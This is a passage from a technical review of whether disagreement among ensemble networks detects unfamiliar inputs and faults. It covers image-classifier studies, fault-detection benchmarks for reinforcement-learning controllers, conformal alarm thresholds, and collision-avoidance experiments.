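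Networks with different weights can still make the same predictions, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its outputs. Fort and colleagues therefore compared predictions on CIFAR-10, using three architectures with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. Networks from separate training runs disagreed on labels much more than snapshots from a single run, which mostly agreed. They also sampled new networks around one trained solution in four ways, including dropout. Some samples had quite different weights, but their predictions stayed close to those of the original network.

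They then showed images of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, and measured the spread of predictions with a score proportional to mutual information. The spread was 0.384 for five separately trained networks, 0.153 for snapshots from one training run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for three methods of sampling around one solution. The starting weights contributed more to the variety than the order of the data did.

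These experiments give a good reason to train members separately, but they do not show that the resulting disagreement identifies unfamiliar images better than each member's own uncertainty does.

### Disagreement when individual uncertainty is equal

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested exactly this. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ as

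$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_c p(c)^2,$$

which is 0 for a certain prediction and grows as the probability spreads over more classes. If $f_m$ is the prediction of member $m$ and $\bar f$ is the average prediction, then

$$U(\bar f) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(f_m) + \mathrm{Var}.$$

The first term on the right is the members' average individual uncertainty. The second is their disagreement, which is the variance of their probabilities for each class, summed over the classes. For the four members that gave an obstacle probabilities of 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%, the average individual uncertainty is 0.18 and the disagreement is 0.32, which add up to 0.50.

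Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement between ensemble members carries its own information about a shift in the images. If it does, disagreement should be higher on a shifted image than on a familiar one, even when the members are individually just as uncertain about both. They used five-member ensembles of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The shifted images included newly collected photographs of the same classes, photographs of those classes from another source, and artificially corrupted images.

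Disagreement was higher on the shifted images overall, as earlier work had found. But when Abe and colleagues compared images with the same average uncertainty across individual members, the difference nearly disappeared. The difference was around 1% in their main examples, a WideResNet-28-10 ensemble on CIFAR-10 and an AlexNet ensemble on ImageNet. In most other cases it was a few percentage points or not statistically significant, and mutual information gave similar results. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images because the individual members were less certain.

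Disagreement can therefore still work as a detector on such images, but a monitor that already measures the members' average uncertainty would gain almost nothing by adding it. Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey lists this work as one of two cautions about treating ensembles as the gold standard. Jain and Bates later found that ensembles capture most epistemic uncertainty. Their finding does not contradict the earlier work, because they studied the sources of mutual information and did not hold individual uncertainty fixed.

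Some artificial corruptions were exceptions. For example, an ensemble of DenseNet-169 networks disagreed considerably more under the strongest Gaussian noise, even at equal individual uncertainty. Abe and colleagues gave these cases less weight because they varied between networks and corruptions, and because earlier work had also found natural shifts more informative. A robot, though, may be more likely to encounter camera noise than a new collection of clean photographs. The exceptions suggest that disagreement might sometimes help detect such noise, but an engineer would need to test the particular network before relying on it.

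Abe and colleagues also showed that the test can detect extra disagreement when it exists. They fitted a Gaussian process to 25 points between 0 and 5, then evaluated it between −5 and 0. Its posterior variance was much higher outside the training range, even at equal noise levels. However, they were comparing exact Bayesian inference on a one-dimensional regression problem with ensembles of image classifiers. The comparison shows that the ensembles behaved differently from Bayesian inference, but not how an ensemble would behave on the same regression problem.

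### What disagreement says about accuracy

An identity used by Abe and colleagues gives disagreement a second meaning. If $B(f,y)$ is the Brier score of prediction $f$ when the true class is $y$, then

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m B(f_m,y) - B(\bar f,y).$$

To see why, write the true class as a vector $\mathbf{1}_y$ and expand the squared distance:

$$B(f,y) = \lVert f \rVert^2 - 2 f \cdot \mathbf{1}_y + 1.$$

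The last two terms, averaged over the members, equal the same terms for the averaged prediction, so they cancel. This leaves the average of $\lVert f_m \rVert^2$ minus $\lVert \bar f \rVert^2$, which is the variance.

In the obstacle example, suppose there is an obstacle. The two members at 90% each have a Brier score of 0.02 and the two at 10% each have 1.62, for an average of 0.82. The averaged prediction scores 0.50, an improvement of 0.32, which equals the disagreement. The improvement would also be 0.32 if there were no obstacle, so a controller can calculate it without knowing whether there is one.

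Disagreement is therefore the amount by which averaging improves on a typical member, not the ensemble's error. If every member assigns 100% probability to the same wrong class, each has the worst possible Brier score of 2, but their disagreement is zero.

Abe and colleagues next asked whether a larger network would improve the same predictions. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. The two had nearly identical results:

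| | Four ResNet-18s | One WideResNet-18-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 94.26% | 94.28% |
| Accuracy, newly collected images | 86.10% | 86.26% |
| Brier score, CIFAR-10 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, newly collected images | 0.210 | 0.210 |

For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on the new ones. Some correlation would arise anyway, because both improvements are measured from the same network's score. Their control comparisons provide stronger evidence. They found no statistically significant difference between how similar the ensemble was to the wide network and how similar two ensembles, or two single networks, of comparable performance were to each other. They concluded that disagreement estimates the improvement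 to expect from a larger model. Dern and colleagues later proved this pattern in random-feature models.

They found the same equivalence in robustness. Across many single networks, performance on familiar images largely predicts performance on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend. An ensemble did better than its members under shift, but about as well as a single network that matched it on familiar images. As one exception, ensembles had some advantage in expected calibration error on the newly collected CIFAR-10 images.

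Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their single networks to check whether the ensemble's advantage came from its greater capacity, and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium to severe corruption. This need not conflict with the findings of Abe and colleagues, who compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on familiar images. Doubling the filters does not guarantee equal performance. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve predictions.

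### Detecting unknown classes

Abe and colleagues used shifted images only from classes the networks had been trained on. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied images from other classes. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD datasets, ranging from similar ImageNet classes to medical images and random noise.

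They compared mutual information with several other scores. One was energy, which comes from a classifier's logits, the raw outputs $v_k$ that it later converts into probabilities:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{v_k}.$$

Higher energy indicates a less familiar input. The table gives the averages over all nine datasets and the results for iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. The single-network figures are averages over the five networks tested separately.

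| Score | Networks | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 | iNaturalist AUROC | iNaturalist FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.860 | 62.1% | 0.896 | 59.2% |
| Mutual information | 5 | 0.835 | 78.8% | 0.820 | 90.1% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 5 | 0.882 | 58.0% | 0.911 | 57.2% |
| Average of the members' entropies | 5 | 0.881 | 57.5% | 0.917 | 52.3% |
| Energy | 1 | 0.886 | 47.7% | 0.908 | 46.2% |
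| Average of the members' energies | 5 | 0.902 | 43.4% | 0.924 | 40.1% |

(Xia and Bouganis do not specify whether their 95% refers to OOD or familiar images, so their FPR95 may not be the share of false alarms. The AUROC does not depend on this choice.)

Mutual information from five networks was worse on average at detecting OOD images than the entropy of one network. The ensemble's total entropy beat the single network's entropy, but the average of the members' entropies, which ignores disagreement, did just as well. As in the experiments by Abe and colleagues, familiar and OOD images with the same average entropy had similar mutual information. Mutual information was slightly higher on images of textures, where adding disagreement improved detection.

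Xia and Bouganis explain that mutual information is high only when members are individually confident and contradict each other. Unknown classes tended to make each member uncertain, which left less room for confident disagreement. With two classes, total entropy cannot exceed 1 bit, so if the members' entropy averages 0.97 bits, their mutual information cannot exceed 0.03 bits. With 200 classes, the maximum total entropy is about 7.6 bits, which leaves much more room for mutual information, so the low values observed in this experiment were not mathematically necessary.

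Results on one dataset, ImageNet-O, also support their explanation. It consists of OOD images chosen because a trained ResNet classified them confidently. Mutual information was the best score on it, probably because the members were individually more confident and could contradict each other. This matters for safety because a monitor based on individual uncertainty is likely to miss confident mistakes. However, ImageNet-O was only one of nine datasets, and its creators had selected the images to fool a network.

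### Why averaging helps

Xia and Bouganis suggest an explanation for the ensemble's better detection that doesn't rely on disagreement, which is to treat each member as its own OOD detector. The members make mistakes on different images, so averaging their scores lets some compensate for others. For example, if one member confidently mistakes an unknown plant for a known flower but the other four are unsure, the average entropy of all five may still be high enough to raise an alarm.

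They support this with Jensen's inequality. If a linear rescaling turns each member's score into a probability that the input is OOD, the averaged probability has a log loss no higher than the members' average log loss. Averaging entropy and averaging energy both improved the mean AUROC in their experiments, although the inequality does not guarantee this because AUROC depends on the ranking of inputs.

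The choice of score made as much difference as the use of an ensemble. Energy from a single network matched the AUROC of the five-network ensemble's entropy, with one forward pass instead of five. Averaging energy over all five networks raised mean AUROC by a further 0.016, the best overall result.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also studied the loss landscape and found more evidence that separately trained networks make different detection errors. Their networks all had low loss on familiar images but very different losses on OOD images. They set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured the share of OOD images that also passed. With RankFeat, a detector that removes the dominant component of a network's internal features, this share ranged from 46.58% to 84.70% across five networks that differed only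 in their random seeds.

The networks' accuracy gave little indication of such differences. Five DenseNet-121 networks, for example, all scored between 74.25% and 74.46% on ImageNet. The variation also depended on the detector. A simpler detector, based on the highest class probability, missed between 55.68% and 60.97% of iNaturalist images. An engineer who tests a detector on a single trained network may therefore get a misleading result, and would need to test it again after retraining.

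Fang and colleagues averaged the networks' logits or internal features before applying a detector, and reported better and more stable detection. This supports running several networks, but not using their disagreement as the detection signal, because averaging discards it.

### Training members to disagree

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested that explicitly making the members' predictions less correlated might improve ensembles, as did Fort and colleagues. By a formula from Fort and colleagues, two ten-class classifiers that are each 90% accurate and make independent errors would give different labels on about 19% of images. In their experiments, separately trained networks disagreed less often than the formula gives for independent errors at the same accuracy, so there is room for more variety.

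The Brier identity implies that this extra variety could make the members' own predictions worse. The ensemble's Brier score cannot be negative, so the members' average score at any input must be at least as large as their disagreement. Training them to have a disagreement of 0.1 on the training images would force their average Brier score there to be at least 0.1. The members would have to become less accurate or less confident on inputs they should know.

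Engineers could instead reward disagreement only on unfamiliar inputs. They would then need examples of such inputs, which an ordinary ensemble does not.

Mixing network designs is another way to increase variety. Abe and colleagues took 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, grouped them by accuracy, and formed ensembles of four from each group. These mixed ensembles were no more robust under shift than single networks with the same performance on familiar images. The experiment measured prediction quality, so mixed designs could still improve OOD detection.

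### From image classifiers to controllers

These results apply most directly to classifiers in a controller's perception system. Such a classifier could encounter both kinds of unfamiliar image, for example a known obstacle in heavy rain and a type of object absent from its training data. For both, an engineer should compare disagreement with the average entropy or energy of the same ensemble members before using disagreement as the alarm score.

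Many ensembles in control perform regression instead, predicting a position, a command or the next state. A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, which ties disagreement to individual uncertainty. With two classes, for instance, the disagreement and average uncertainty defined by Abe and colleagues cannot total more than 0.5. Regression has no such limit, so the three steering networks that output −0.30, 0.05 and 0.40 could each predict a small variance or a large one without changing their disagreement.

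The finding that individual uncertainty can replace disagreement has no direct equivalent for plain regression networks trained on squared error. These networks have no learned variance, class probabilities or logits from which to compute individual uncertainty, entropy or energy.

The number of input dimensions may matter too. Xia and Bouganis observe that demonstrations that disagreement grows with distance from the training data tend to use simple, low-dimensional problems, like the cubic curve that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues fitted. They treat this as a weakness of the evidence for image classifiers. But the task of a controller that receives a few joint angles and speeds may be more like those simple problems than like ImageNet.

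Capacity is another difference. Abe and colleagues expect that many of their results follow from using networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly, and they planned to repeat the experiments with weaker models. A small dynamics model trained on a long, noisy record of a robot's movements may not fit its data perfectly.

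## Detection experiments on control trajectories

Unlike an image classifier, a controller partly determines its own inputs, because each command changes the state it observes next. The natural unit of data is therefore the transition $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, made up of a state, a command and the state that followed. Most detection experiments on transitions use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a policy learns by trial and error to earn a reward, usually in simulated runs called episodes.

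### Normal observations in abnormal transitions

A fault can affect the sensors, the actuators or the dynamics (how the system responds to commands). In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) call a fault sensory if it changes only what the policy observes, as a smudged camera lens does, and semantic if it changes how the environment behaves, as a change in gravity does.

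A delayed sensor or a stuck actuator can leave every observation looking normal. If a spacecraft's altitude readings arrive half a second late, each reading is still an altitude the craft had. The error shows only when readings are compared with commands, for example when the main engine fires and the next reading shows no response. If an engine sticks, the log may record the command that the policy gave, and only the motion that follows shows that the engine did something else. A monitor that scores observations one at a time cannot detect such faults until they produce unusual states.

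### Disagreement about values and commands

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) trained policies for three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging a pendulum upright (Pendulum) and playing the video game Pong from images. They changed the physics of Cartpole and Pendulum, including gravity, masses and lengths, and corrupted the Pong images with noise, blur or pixelation. They tested detectors on modified versions in which the trained policy failed.

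They compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout and with DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of random units. The score was the spread of the networks' outputs, which were estimates of each action's value in Cartpole and Pong and commands in Pendulum. The table gives each method's best AUROC on any modified version of each task:

| Task | Ensemble | Dropout | DropConnect |
|---|---|---|---|
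| Cartpole | 0.993 | 0.780 | 0.992 |
| Pendulum | 0.619 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| Pong | 0.910 | Not tested | 0.828 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro concluded that ensembles did best overall, partly because their results varied less between trials. But these scores are the best of five trials, and the averages are closer. On Cartpole with a pole four times the normal length, ensembles averaged 0.883 and DropConnect 0.880. In Pong, DropConnect had the higher best score in four of the six noise settings, and the ensembles' large advantage came from blur and pixelation.

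The ensemble's mean AUROC sometimes fell as corruption became more severe. It fell from 0.897 to 0.834 as motion blur increased, and from 0.823 to 0.634 as pixelation increased. A monitor that detects mild corruption therefore may not detect severe corruption.

The ensemble did poorly on Pendulum, averaging about 0.60 on its best version. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro suggest that the training algorithm may matter, since they trained the Pendulum policy differently from the other two, but they call for more experiments. They also describe earlier tests by Sedlmeier and colleagues in a grid world and a lunar-lander simulation. An ensemble with prior functions, the fixed random networks that Osband and colleagues proposed, did best of the three methods in those tests.

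### Two scores from the same kind of ensemble

For an ensemble of dynamics models, whose members predict the next state, disagreement is

$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert \hat s^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar s_{t+1} \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}$ is the prediction of member $m$ and $\bar s_{t+1}$ is the average prediction. The state that actually followed, $s_{t+1}$, does not appear in the formula, which is why disagreement can miss concept shifts such as worn actuators. It can rise only after the fault has carried the system into unfamiliar states or led the policy to unfamiliar commands.

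In 2023, Haider and colleagues proposed a score that uses the outcome, in a detector called the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). Each member predicts a distribution over the next state, and the monitor draws $K$ samples from each. The score is the smallest squared distance between any sample and the state that actually followed:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

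Three members that predict a craft's next speed show how different the two scores are. For simplicity, each member contributes one sample, equal to its prediction:

| Predicted speeds | Actual speed | Disagreement | PEDM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.2, 1.0, 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0 |

PEDM's score is the smallest prediction error among the ensemble members, so it rises when they agree on the wrong speed but not when they disagree and one is right. The disagreement score does the opposite. A wide spread of predictions can therefore make a PEDM alarm less likely.

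Disagreement has an advantage in timing, because it is available before the controller executes a command. PEDM must wait for the result.

According to Nasvytis and colleagues, Haider and colleagues originally tested PEDM by changing gravity or body velocities in Cartpole and three simulated robots (one that runs and two arms). PEDM had a higher AUROC than the other detectors on almost all the changes. On an earlier benchmark by Danesh and Fern, it tied with a recurrent network that predicts several steps ahead.

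### Faults that unfold over several steps

Nasvytis and colleagues argue that such tests leave out an important kind of fault. They mostly add independent noise at each step or make a constant change to the physics, whereas dust on a lens causes errors that are related from one moment to the next. To simulate this, they trained policies with random noise already present and then changed only its pattern over time. In one version, the noise $Y_t$ at each step depends on the noise one step earlier:

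$$Y_t = \phi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\phi$ sets the strength of the dependence and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise. In another version, it depends on the noise two steps earlier.

PEDM could barely detect the change. Its average AUROC was 0.51 when the observations were pure noise, 0.59 with noise added to the observations of Cartpole, Reacher (a robot arm) and Acrobot (a two-link pendulum), and 0.57 with noise added to the state itself. The main exception was one-step dependence in Reacher's observations, where PEDM scored between 0.81 and 0.87.

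DEXTER, the researchers' own detector, computes many statistics, such as the median and the correlation between successive values, for each state variable over the last ten observations. It passes them to an isolation forest, which divides data at random and counts the divisions needed to separate one point from the rest. Unusual points usually need fewer. DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83 on the pure-noise tests, and did best in 28 of the 30 settings with noise in the observations or the state.

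On more conventional faults, which detector did better depended on severity. Across Cartpole and Reacher, DEXTER had the higher AUROC in nine of ten comparisons on mild faults, and PEDM in nine of ten on severe ones. On severe Cartpole faults, with both detectors accumulating their scores over time, PEDM took between 1.1 and 2.9 steps on average to raise an alarm, while DEXTER took at least 50. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors. They did not test ensemble disagreement, but like PEDM it scores one step at a time, so it may miss the same patterns.

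Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics per variable with two. One is the mean of the window. The other is the similarity between the latest value and the earlier ones,

$$k = s \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i (x_{\text{last}} - x_i)^2\right),$$

where $s$ and $\sigma$ are scaling constants. They report about 600 times less computation, apparently compared with DEXTER, and accuracy about 5 percentage points higher on average. DEEDEE needs no neural network, although it still needs clean trajectories to fit its isolation forests.

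### Eight detectors on one lunar lander

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors, including disagreement and PEDM, on one trained policy for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight state variables and four commands (no engine, left, main or right). They fitted the detectors to 30 clean trajectories and tested them on 20 episodes for each of nine faults. Each episode ran for up to 500 steps, and the fault began at step 166.

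| Fault | Effect | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Adds random noise to the readings | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Sets random readings to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Correlation break | Shuffles some variables' readings in time | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Regime switch | Shifts the readings and widens their spread | Density estimate | 0.997 |
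| Observation delay | Replaces readings with earlier ones | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Stuck actuator | Repeats an earlier engine command | Density estimate | 0.919 |
| Dynamics scaling | Enlarges every change of state | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Enlarges changes only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |
| Gradual drift | Enlarges changes by an amount that grows over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 |

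Mittag and colleagues edited recorded flights to add the five faults that alter readings. They applied the other four during flight, so that the policy reacted to their effects.

In trajectory tests, unlike image tests, a detector's score may change naturally as the lander approaches the ground, so comparing late, faulty steps with early, clean ones can make it seem to detect a fault when it is only tracking the phase of the flight. To check this, Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of entirely clean flights as faulty. Disagreement and PEDM both appeared to detect the nonexistent fault, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. The main results therefore compare each faulty step with the same step of a clean flight that began from the same random seed. For a detector that measures how quickly nearby trajectories separate, this comparison lowered the average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539.

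The table gives averages over the nine faults, with the delay measured in steps after the fault began:

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | FPR95 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Smallest prediction error of an ensemble | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Density estimate | Rarity among clean data | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
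| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of an ensemble's predictions | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the input | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the clean average, scaled by spread | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Separation of nearby trajectories | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum | Accumulated deviation from normal | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

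Ensemble disagreement ranked fourth and was not the best detector for any fault. Its FPR95 averaged 0.642, ranging from 0.062 on its easiest fault to 0.944 on its hardest. The ensemble members trained on different resamples of the data, so the experiment did not test a standard deep ensemble.

PEDM was the best at scoring faulty steps above clean ones but the slowest to raise an alarm, mainly because of its threshold. Mittag and colleagues set the threshold for most detectors at a high percentile of clean scores, but for PEDM they used the highest score on clean transitions held out from training. In the dynamics-scaling test, faulty steps generally scored higher than matching clean ones, but flights continued for an average of 297 steps before any score passed the threshold.

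The average delays also count each flight without an alarm as 334 steps, the number remaining after the fault began. PEDM's average of 272 therefore combines late alarms with missed faults. For action-conditioned dynamics, its mean delay was the full 334 steps, so it raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights. Disagreement averaged 132 steps, but its threshold followed a more permissive rule, so the shorter delay does not show that it is a faster signal.

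Mittag and colleagues present these results as a demonstration of their framework, and the ranking may not hold elsewhere because it comes from one policy in one simulated environment with only eight state variables. Fault severity also matters, as PEDM's AUROC for dynamics scaling was 0.608 at a severity of 0.1 and 0.927 at 0.8, the same value as in the main results. The detectors scored the flights after they ended, so no controller acted on an alarm.

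### Results across six environments

In a follow-up paper, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The environments were LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated walking or running robots, and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The main comparison used the four faults whose severity they could control in every environment: sensor noise, sensor dropout, regime switches and stuck actuators.

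Ensemble disagreement had a mean AUROC of 0.864, ranking ninth of the fifteen methods. PEDM scored 0.917, and the ordinary prediction error of a single network scored 0.911. Most of PEDM's advantage over disagreement therefore came from comparing predictions with outcomes, which does not require an ensemble.

This time the researchers set almost every threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores. PEDM raised an alarm after 12.5 steps on average and disagreement after 27.1, whereas disagreement was faster in the LunarLander study. The two studies used different faults and environments, but the result supports the explanation that PEDM was slower in the LunarLander study because of its threshold.

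When false alarms are this frequent, some apparently quick detections may be false alarms that happened to follow the fault. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would raise its first after about 20 steps, whether or not there was a fault. Real scores are correlated from step to step, so false alarms tend to cluster and leave longer gaps. Lyapunov divergence, for example, had a delay of 225 steps at the same clean alarm rate.

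Separate results for faults that the researchers could test in only some environments show where disagreement is weakest:

| Environment and fault | Disagreement AUROC | Single-network error AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, correlation break | 0.668 | 0.898 |
| LunarLander, observation delay | 0.518 | 0.688 |
| LunarLander, dynamics scaling | 0.536 | 0.686 |
| LunarLander, gradual drift | 0.526 | 0.633 |
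| Acrobot, dynamics scaling | 0.587 | 0.868 |
| Acrobot, gradual drift | 0.563 | 0.798 |

Ensemble disagreement detected delays and changes in dynamics at close to chance level, as its formula would suggest. These faults often leave the state and command within the familiar range, where the members agree. The single network did better on every row because its score includes the next state.

A detector called ACTI had the highest AUROC in the main comparison, 0.958. It uses one network to predict the next state and another to predict the previous state, adjusts the scores for their normal value at each time step, and averages them over 20 steps. A version with only the forward network did about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner, and the researchers recommend it instead.

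Averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040 at medium severity, almost exactly its overall lead over PEDM. The PEDM and disagreement scores were not averaged, so some of the gap may come from averaging, which could help them too. The adjustment for each time step would be hard to apply to a car or delivery robot, whose journeys do not follow a fixed schedule.

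### Setting an alarm threshold

Split conformal calibration sets an alarm threshold from clean data, without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution:

1. Train the ensemble, then collect $n$ scores on clean data that took no part in the training.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
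4. Raise an alarm when a new score exceeds the threshold.

With 999 clean scores and a target of 1%, $k$ is 990. If a new clean score is exchangeable with the others, meaning that any ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely, it has the same chance of taking each of the 1,000 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 in 1,000. In general,

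$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

By the same calculation, PEDM's rule in the LunarLander study was strict. It set the threshold at the maximum of $n$ clean scores, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of at most $1/(n+1)$, or about 1 in 3,000 if there are 3,000 held-out scores.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that assigned random numbers to its inputs would satisfy it at a 1% false-alarm rate but detect only 1% of faulty steps. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so with any one set of 999 independent scores, the actual false-alarm rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%.

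Scores from successive time steps are not exchangeable. Twenty clean runs of 500 steps provide 10,000 scores, but if one run had strong wind, most of the highest scores might come from that run. The monitor could then raise no alarms on calm days and many on windy ones. The average alarm rate over all days might still be near 1%, but 20 runs would give only a rough estimate of how common windy days are.

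One solution is to treat each run as a single data point and calibrate on its highest score. Nasvytis and colleagues do something similar for the version of DEXTER that accumulates scores, setting its threshold so that about 1% of clean episodes raise an alarm. If runs are exchangeable, calibrating by run controls the chance of any false alarm during a run, but it requires far more data. With 20 clean runs, the lowest false-alarm rate it can guarantee is 1 in 21, or about 4.8% of runs, and guaranteeing 1% requires at least 99 runs.

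A change in normal operating conditions also breaks the assumption. If engineers calibrate a delivery robot's detector in summer, wet leaves in autumn may raise its scores even though the robot still drives well. The false-alarm rate could then be much higher than the target. The fallback controller can cause a similar problem by taking the robot into states that the normal controller never visited during calibration.

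In 2025, Prashant and colleagues applied conformal calibration to a model of RL transitions. Aljaafari and colleagues describe the method as appealing in principle but sensitive to errors in the learned model. These errors can cause the monitor to detect fewer faults, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds if the scores remain exchangeable.

### How often false alarms occur

At $f$ decisions a second and a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ per decision, the average time between false alarms is $1/(f\alpha)$ seconds. The table assumes 20 decisions a second:

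| False-alarm rate per decision | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|
| 64.2% (disagreement's FPR95 on LunarLander) | 0.08 seconds |
| 37.8% (PEDM's FPR95 on LunarLander) | 0.13 seconds |
| 5% | 1 second |
| 1% | 5 seconds |
| 0.1% | 50 seconds |
| 1 in 72,000 | 1 hour |

The controller makes $20 \times 3{,}600 = 72{,}000$ decisions an hour, so one false alarm an hour requires a false-alarm rate of 1 in 72,000. These averages hold even when scores depend on one another, but the alarms may come in bursts. If each burst lasted one second and contained 20 alarms, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce a burst every 100 seconds on average. That might be tolerable if the robot only slows down briefly, but probably not if it stops and calls an operator.

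Conformal calibration to a false-alarm rate of 1 in 72,000 would need at least 71,999 clean scores, or about an hour of operation. With exactly that many, the threshold would be the highest score, so a single unusual moment would determine it. Even if the scores were independent, there would be about a 5% chance that the actual false-alarm rate was more than three times the target.

The benchmarks do not show how many faults disagreement would detect at such a strict threshold. For each fault in the LunarLander study, the 20 clean comparison flights provide only 6,680 steps after the point where the fault would begin, less than a tenth of the decisions in one hour. AUROC helps little because it summarises all thresholds, including many that would raise alarms several times a second.

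A detector that accumulates evidence over time can catch small, persistent faults without acting on every high score, but it may raise the alarm later. In the six-environment study, DEXTER took 46.4 steps on average to raise an alarm, and the version that accumulates its scores took 131.8. At 20 decisions a second, those delays are 2.3 and 6.6 seconds.

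## Closed-loop experiments with controllers that act on disagreement

A detector can score faulty steps well above clean ones and still prevent no accidents. The alarm has to come while the controller can still avoid the harm, and the response has to be safer than carrying on. Only a closed-loop test, in which the controller's actions determine what it sees next, measures both. Even slowing down at random makes a vehicle's collisions less severe, so a good trial compares the ensemble with a controller that is simply more cautious, as well as with one that ignores uncertainty.

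### Slowing down where collision predictions vary

A robot that learns to avoid obstacles by trial and error must hit some of them during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) presents an early design meant to keep those collisions at low speed.

Each member of their ensemble receives a small camera image and a sequence of planned velocity commands. It outputs a number $f$, which the logistic function $L(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$ turns into a probability of collision. The members train on different resamples of the robot's experience, and the controller also runs them with dropout, so this is not a standard deep ensemble. The controller combines the mean and standard deviation of all the outputs into a pessimistic probability:

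$$\tilde P = L\big(\mathrm{mean}(f) + \lambda\,\mathrm{std}(f)\big).$$

A larger weight $\lambda$ makes the controller more cautious. If the outputs have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 3, the probability is 1.8% when $\lambda$ is 0 and 27% when $\lambda$ is 1. Kahn and colleagues measure the spread before applying the logistic function because that function flattens differences near 0 and 1, which could hide disagreement about an apparently safe route.

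For each of a fixed set of command sequences, the controller multiplies $\tilde P$ by the square of the speed and adds a penalty for missing the target speed. It picks the sequence with the lowest total, executes the first command, and plans again, a method called model predictive control (MPC). The robot slows down as disagreement grows, without an alarm threshold or a separate fallback controller.

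In simulation, a quadrotor with an ensemble of 50 networks learned to fly past a cylinder at a target speed of 0.5 metres a second. With $\lambda$ at 0, it came close to the target speed by the end of training but crashed at high speed along the way. Positive values of $\lambda$ made the crashes slower, but large values also reduced final performance because a more cautious quadrotor took longer to learn.

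Kahn and colleagues replaced the spread of the ensemble's predictions with a constant to check whether general caution would work as well. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and reduced performance. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the quadrotor performed far worse. The ensemble's benefit therefore depended on where its predictions varied.

On real robots the ensemble had only five networks, because the controller had to finish its calculations in time. A quadrotor flying around one obstacle had substantially fewer collisions when it used the ensemble's spread, especially at higher speeds, but it took longer to approach its target speed of 1.6 metres a second. A human pilot took over whenever a crash seemed imminent, and the researchers counted each takeover as a collision.

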